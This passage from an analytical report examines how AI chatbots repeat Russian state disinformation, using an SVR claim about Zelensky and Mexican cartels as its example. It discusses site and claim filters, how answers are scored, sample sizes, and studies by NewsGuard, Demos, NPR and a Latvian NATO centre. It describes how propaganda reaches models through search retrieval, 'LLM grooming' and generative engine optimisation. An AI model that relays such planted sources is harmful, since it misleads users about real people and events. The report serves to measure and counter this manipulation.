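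In the invented search results, seven of the ten pages are based on the SVR's statement. A list that bans RT, Izvestia and Sputnik's main site, but not Sputnik Brasil's separate address, would remove three of them. Four of the remaining seven results would still be based on the statement: Sputnik Brasil, Kommersant, SB News and the Mexican article. The ban would also remove three of the most recognisable propaganda outlets, and so some of the clues that might have led the model to discount the story.

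An American outlet that repeated the claim would be even harder to filter, because a site list covers publishers, not their sources. Maristany de las Casas found DeepSeek linking to VT Foreign Policy, formerly the American website Veterans Today, which is known to spread material from Russian-aligned operations. A company could justify banning that site, but banning a large American news organisation over one article about Zelensky and the cartels would be hard to justify, since users would lose everything else it publishes. Reporting that Russia has made an accusation is also legitimate journalism.

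A filter can check claims as well as sites. NewsGuard says that adding two of its data sets to commercial models "completely eliminated" false answers to questions about a set of Russian falsehoods, while the ten leading chatbots repeated disinformation in one answer out of five. NewsGuard sells such data, so it has an interest in the result, and a model should do well on falsehoods that the data already describe. A claim filter could in principle catch the SVR's allegations on an American site. It would have to block the claim that officials close to Zelensky took the cartels' money but allow the reports that cartel members trained in Ukraine. Someone would also have to add the false claim to the data before the first users asked about it.

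## Which chatbots repeated the story, and how such tests are scored

No account of the results of Gurov's tests has turned up, so it is not known which chatbots repeated the cartel story. Other missing details include the chatbots' versions, the question and its language, whether web search was on, how many times Gurov asked, the answers and any sources they cited, and any reply from the companies. It would be unfair to assume that any particular well-known product failed.

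Another case from the same period is easier to check. On 20 October 2026, the day of the SVR's statement, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims. Because the article names the companies, others can put the same question to their products, and the companies can dispute the finding.

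The most important thing missing from Gurov's case is the text of the chatbots' answers. Without it, nobody can tell whether a chatbot repeated the unsupported part of the cartel story or the part that is probably true.

### Scoring an answer that is partly right

Testers commonly sort answers into three groups. A repeat presents the false claim as true, a debunk rejects it, and a decline takes no position.

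This scoring works well when a claim is entirely false. Gizmodo describes one such claim from NewsGuard's early 2025 audit, that Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. An answer counts as a repeat if it says he banned it and as a debunk if it says he didn't.

The cartel story is harder to score. Suppose a tester asks, "Is Zelensky training Mexican drug cartels?" and a chatbot answers, "Cartel members have learned drone skills in Ukraine."

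Under a strict rule, an answer is a repeat only if it asserts the unsupported claim that Zelensky or his government trains the cartels. The invented answer mentions neither Zelensky nor his government, and what it says is probably true, so it isn't a repeat. It isn't a debunk either, because it doesn't tell the user that there is no evidence against Zelensky. The only label left is "decline", which fits poorly because the answer makes a definite statement.

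Under a loose rule, an answer counts as a repeat if it supports any part of the story without separating that part from the rest. The invented answer now counts. The argument for this rule is that someone who asks about Zelensky and gets this reply will probably take it as a yes.

Small changes in wording can move an answer from one group to another, as these invented answers to the same question show:

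| Invented answer | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cartel members have learned drone skills in Ukraine. | Decline | Repeat |
| Yes, cartel members have learned drone skills in Ukraine. | Open to dispute | Repeat |
| Russian intelligence says cartels paid officials close to Zelensky for drone training. | Decline | Repeat |
| Cartel members have learned drone skills in Ukraine, but there is no evidence that Zelensky arranged it. | Debunk | Debunk |
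| Zelensky's government trains cartel fighters in return for drug money. | Repeat | Repeat |

A newspaper could accurately report different results from the same test, depending on the scoring rule. If 2 of 20 answers accuse Zelensky's government, 8 say only that cartel members learned drone skills in Ukraine, and 10 reject the accusation, the chatbot repeats the story in 10 per cent of answers under the strict rule and 50 per cent under the loose one.

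The strict rule seems better for the cartel story because it doesn't penalise a chatbot for an accurate statement. But the tester should report the eight incomplete answers separately, since they could still mislead people. Scoring each claim on its own also helps, since a chatbot can easily repeat the claim about training and leave out the one about payments.

The claim about the payments is also hard to score, because it is unsupported but not disproved. About the best answer a chatbot can give is "There is no public evidence of such payments." Read literally, that leaves open whether the payments happened, so a strict scorer could mark it as a decline. A tester needs to decide before the test that such an answer counts as a debunk, or the most accurate chatbot may get a poor score.

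How testers treat declines also affects published results. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report a NewsGuard audit in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for ten Western chatbots. "Failed to debunk" covers declines as well as repeats, and the gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often refused to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. A refusal is unhelpful but doesn't give the user a false belief, so the two percentages don't show that the Chinese chatbots spread twice as many falsehoods.

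Counting refusals as failures also raises the failure rate in NewsGuard's 2025 audit of the Pravda network from about 34 to 52 per cent, though the chatbots' answers are the same.

Two people should score the answers separately, because borderline cases like the invented one require judgement. High agreement between them can be misleading when repeats are rare. If each scorer marks a tenth of the answers as repeats at random, the two will still agree on about 82 per cent of the answers, mostly ones that neither marked as a repeat.

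### Why one try proves little

A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, as Mistral Large did in GDI's study. If a chatbot repeats the cartel story 20 per cent of the time, someone who asks once has an 80 per cent chance of getting an acceptable answer and concluding that the chatbot is safe.

The chance of getting only acceptable answers in *n* independent tries is 0.8ⁿ, or about 11 per cent for ten tries. The tester needs 14 tries to have at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing the chatbot repeat the story.

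Even ten acceptable answers out of ten are weak evidence that a chatbot doesn't repeat the story. A chatbot that repeated it 25 per cent of the time would pass about one such test in 18. After 100 acceptable answers out of 100, the tester can be much more confident, because a chatbot that repeated the story just 3 per cent of the time would pass less than 5 per cent of such tests.

A single bad answer also shows only that a chatbot can repeat the story, not that it usually does. The more chatbots and stories someone tests, the more likely they are to get at least one bad answer. If ten chatbots each repeat false stories 5 per cent of the time, and each is asked once about one story, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will repeat it. If each is asked about five stories, the chance of at least one bad answer is 92 per cent. The cartel story was one of several cases in Gurov's report,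 so it matters whether Gurov tested them all equally and reported the good answers along with the bad.

These calculations assume that the tries are independent, so they don't hold for ten tries in the same conversation. Ten new conversations on the same afternoon are closer to independent, but the chatbot will probably find much the same web pages each time. If Sputnik ranks first that day, all ten answers may be affected. Spreading the tries over several days reduces this problem.

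The results are also harder to interpret later because the web changes after a test. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that models begin to cite debunks and reliable reporting once they are available, and that NewsGuard tests false claims in the month they are spreading. Location, language, subscription tier and earlier conversations can also affect the answers, and companies regularly adjust their models. Failing to reproduce a bad answer a month later therefore doesn't show that the original tester made a mistake.

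If Gurov asked about the SVR's October claims, the tests must have taken place within about six weeks of the statement, when chatbots could find little else on the subject. A chatbot could therefore do better today without any change to its model.

In Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), journalists put four questions containing Kremlin propaganda to the free versions of five chatbots, in Latvian and Russian. Grok used Kremlin sources most often, and Gemini was the most neutral. If the journalists asked each question once in each language, they had only eight answers from each chatbot. A chatbot that uses Kremlin sources in 20 per cent of its answers would use none in eight answers about 17 per cent of the time. A test that small can still uncover a problem, but a second test could easily produce a different ranking.

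Asking the same question more times doesn't make up for a narrow choice of questions. A tester who asks a chatbot about the cartel claim 1,000 times will learn precisely how it handles that claim, but almost nothing about how it handles other Russian claims.

### Counting citations

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, is the largest of the recent tests. It counted sources in 18,263 answers to questions about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The answers came from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search assistant and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above Google's search results.

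The researchers recorded how often the answers cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced. The rate was 34.6 per cent in Russian, 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian, and it varied substantially between assistants. The answers were still generally factual.

The 34.6 per cent covers all Russian answers that cited such a source, whether or not they contained propaganda. It would include an answer that gave the correct closing time for polling stations and linked to Sputnik. A false answer about Zelensky and the cartels would not be counted if the assistant cited a Mexican newspaper or no source at all. False answers without an obvious Russian source do occur, as with Gemini in the test by Alyukov and colleagues.

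Citations still matter because a user who gets a correct polling time from Sputnik may trust the site more when it reports on Ukraine. The assistants rarely told users that a source was affiliated with a state. GDI points out that a citation lets the reader investigate further, but also says that 60 per cent of searches now end without a click on any result. If users treat chatbots' links the same way, most will never see which site the answer came from.

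The Latvian study attributes these citations mainly to the way the assistants retrieve pages, not to coordinated interference. Hostile sources did not appear more often as the election approached, as they might have if Russia had been flooding the web with material to influence it. Their frequency could also have stayed flat if a campaign had reached full strength before the measurements began, but the study's other results fit the simpler explanation that retrieval is responsible. The covert Pravda network accounted for only 1 per cent of the hostile citations, and most of the rest went to Russian state media and institutions that operate openly.

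These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. This is compatible with the data-void explanation, because Alyukov and colleagues based that explanation on links to the Pravda network, which seems to get into answers when a search engine finds little else. Openly Russian outlets such as TASS cover nearly every major subject, so they can appear in a search even when other sources are plentiful, especially if the user writes in Russian. The cartel story could get into answers in both ways, because its source is an openly Russian agency and few other outlets have investigated the supposed payments.

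Russian-language answers about Sweden's 2026 election cited hostile sources in 20.9 per cent of cases, which suggests that the language effect is not limited to Latvia. The researchers attribute part of the higher Latvian figure to the country's Russian-language media, which Moscow has tried to influence for years.

The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes another test, in which researchers put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35 per cent of their answers about foreign policy. The similarity to the Latvian figure of 34.6 per cent is a coincidence, because this count included Chinese outlets such as Global Times as well as Russia's RT.

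The same researchers reported that 90 per cent of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36 per cent contained a factual error. An answer could be entirely correct and still fail because of a source or a political slant, so the 90 per cent figure is a poor measure of how often users received false information.

### Counting what the answers claim

In July 2026 Demos published its test of how chatbots' answers used propaganda. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes the design. The researchers took 50 narratives from ten articles by Prigozhin's Foundation to Battle Injustice and wrote prompts in English, German and French. They submitted these to models from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral and got about 3,000 answers, or four for each combination of narrative, language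 and model if the researchers spread them evenly.

They sorted most of the answers into three groups:

- 16.6 per cent endorsed the foundation's claims, repeated them uncritically or presented its reporting as a legitimate part of the debate.
- 30.9 per cent discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions.
- 52 per cent rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

These groups don't match the usual three scores. The first is broader than "repeat" because it can include answers that present a claim as one side of a debate without accepting it, so the strict rule would probably give a figure below 16.6 per cent. Answers in the second group engaged with the subject, so they don't fit "decline", and some may have been quite accurate but left out the source. Adding the two groups and reporting that chatbots "failed" 47.5 per cent of the time would hide these differences.

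In one of the worst answers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence that processed human meat was going to Ukrainian army warehouses and shops. Carl Miller, one of the researchers, called the claims they had chosen "lurid". The SVR's claims about the cartels are much more plausible and probably partly true, so a model that presents the human meat story as true would probably make mistakes about them too.

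The foundation's site may be unusually good at attracting chatbots. According to Nilsson-Julien, the researchers found that hundreds of small technical details made it look like a genuine human rights organisation. Businesses use similar methods to get their products into chatbots' answers, a practice called generative engine optimisation. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller counts more than 50 companies that offer it. Demos doesn't accuse these companies of working for Russia, but warns that a state could easily use the same techniques. Demos's results therefore apply best to sites that pose as something else, unlike those of RT and the SVR.

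The choice of models also probably makes the leading consumer chatbots look worse than they are. Miller describes all five as frontier models, but GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2 were released as smaller, cheaper versions, and better models were available by July 2026. The results are still useful because many businesses build their own chatbots on cheap models.

A test of consumer products in August had a more encouraging result. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with two NewsGuard researchers, Isis Blachez and Ines Chomnalez, to write 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia and put them to popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and to the largest search engines. The tools rejected about 75 per cent of the false claims. They did not necessarily repeat all of the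 other 25 per cent, since a tool can also fail to reject a claim by taking no position.

All the narratives had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so fact-checkers had had little time to examine them. This makes the test more relevant to the SVR's October claims than one based on old, famous falsehoods.

NPR found that the AI summaries above search results may deserve more caution than chatbots, depending on the product. Someone who searches for "Zelensky cartels" may therefore get a less reliable answer than someone who asks a chatbot. People often read these search summaries without having decided to ask an AI.

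Thirty questions are enough to show roughly how well a tool performs, but too few to rank tools with similar scores. If a tool answers each question once and rejects 75 per cent of the claims, the margin of error is about plus or minus 15 percentage points, so a tool that scored 85 per cent might be no better.

### Why the rates differ

| Test | Subject | Size | What the researchers counted | Result |
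|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvian election | 18,263 answers | Citations of hostile-state sources | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |
| The Star | Foreign policy | Part of a test with over 3,100 questions | Citations of state-controlled sources | 35% |
| Demos, as reported by Nilsson-Julien | Claims from one Russian organisation | About 3,000 answers | Support for the claims; rejection | 16.6%; 52% |
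| NPR | Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods | 30 questions | Rejection of the claims | About 75% |
| Lin and Blachez | Pro-China falsehoods | 10 Western chatbots | Failure to debunk | 24% |

The first two rows measure where chatbots get their information, and the other three measure how they respond to a false claim, so the two groups can't be compared. A chatbot could cite Russian state media in every answer and still reject every falsehood, or do the reverse.

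The rejection rates found by Demos and NPR are closer to comparable, but they still differ by about 23 percentage points. One likely reason is that Demos tested developer versions of several cheap models, while NPR tested finished products. The claims also differed, as Demos took all of its narratives from one organisation whose site chatbots seem prone to use, while NPR used falsehoods from three countries. The simplest way to find out which difference matters more would be to put Demos's prompts to the products NPR tested.

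NPR's result is close to the 24 per cent failure rate for Western chatbots in the NewsGuard audit published the same month, which makes it somewhat less likely that the figure is a fluke. But Blachez worked on both tests and probably applied similar standards, so they could share the same mistakes.

Chatbots can repeat the same false claims more often in one language than in another. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 AI tools on ten pro-China falsehoods. The tools repeated them 33 per cent of the time in Mandarin and 24 per cent in English. NewsGuard attributes the gap to differences in the sources and systems the tools rely on in each language. If Gurov asked about the cartels in Russian or Slovenian, the answers may not be a good guide to what an American would get in English.

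NewsGuard found that chatbots failed to debunk 52 per cent of the Pravda network's claims in early 2025, and that Western chatbots failed to debunk 24 per cent of the pro-China claims in August 2026. Some of the difference is probably real, since models improved a great deal in that time. But the claims came from different countries, and the later audit can't show how today's chatbots would handle the earlier questions.

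### What the companies replied

No company is known to have commented on the cartel story. Several responded to the Demos test, and their replies show what they might say about Gurov's results.

OpenAI told Euronews that Demos had used a since-retired model that had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. This is a fair objection to using the test as evidence about ChatGPT, but the answers were still false, and people may well have used the model through other companies' apps without knowing it. InternetUA reported another reply, in which OpenAI said that ChatGPT draws on a wide range of public sources, cites them openly and filters harmful content. A citation helps users who recognise the source, but few people would know that the Foundation to Battle Injustice is a Russian propaganda organisation.

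Mistral said it takes disinformation extremely seriously and keeps investing in ways to detect it. It also said that the test used raw models, whose settings developers can choose, while its finished product, Vibe Work, has built-in reasoning and checks the context. The distinction is reasonable, but Mistral would have to run the same prompts through Vibe Work to show that it does better.

A source familiar with Anthropic told Nilsson-Julien that the company has a team that detects and disrupts foreign influence operations, and that Claude should present a wide range of perspectives, especially when a source may have an agenda. In the cartel story, this approach would help the user if Claude set the SVR's accusation beside the Ukrainian investigation of infiltrators. But if Claude presented "Zelensky took the cartels' money" and "he didn't" as equally respectable views, it would come close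 to what Demos criticised, because only the first is a claim that needs evidence.

Google and xAI had not replied when Euronews published its article.
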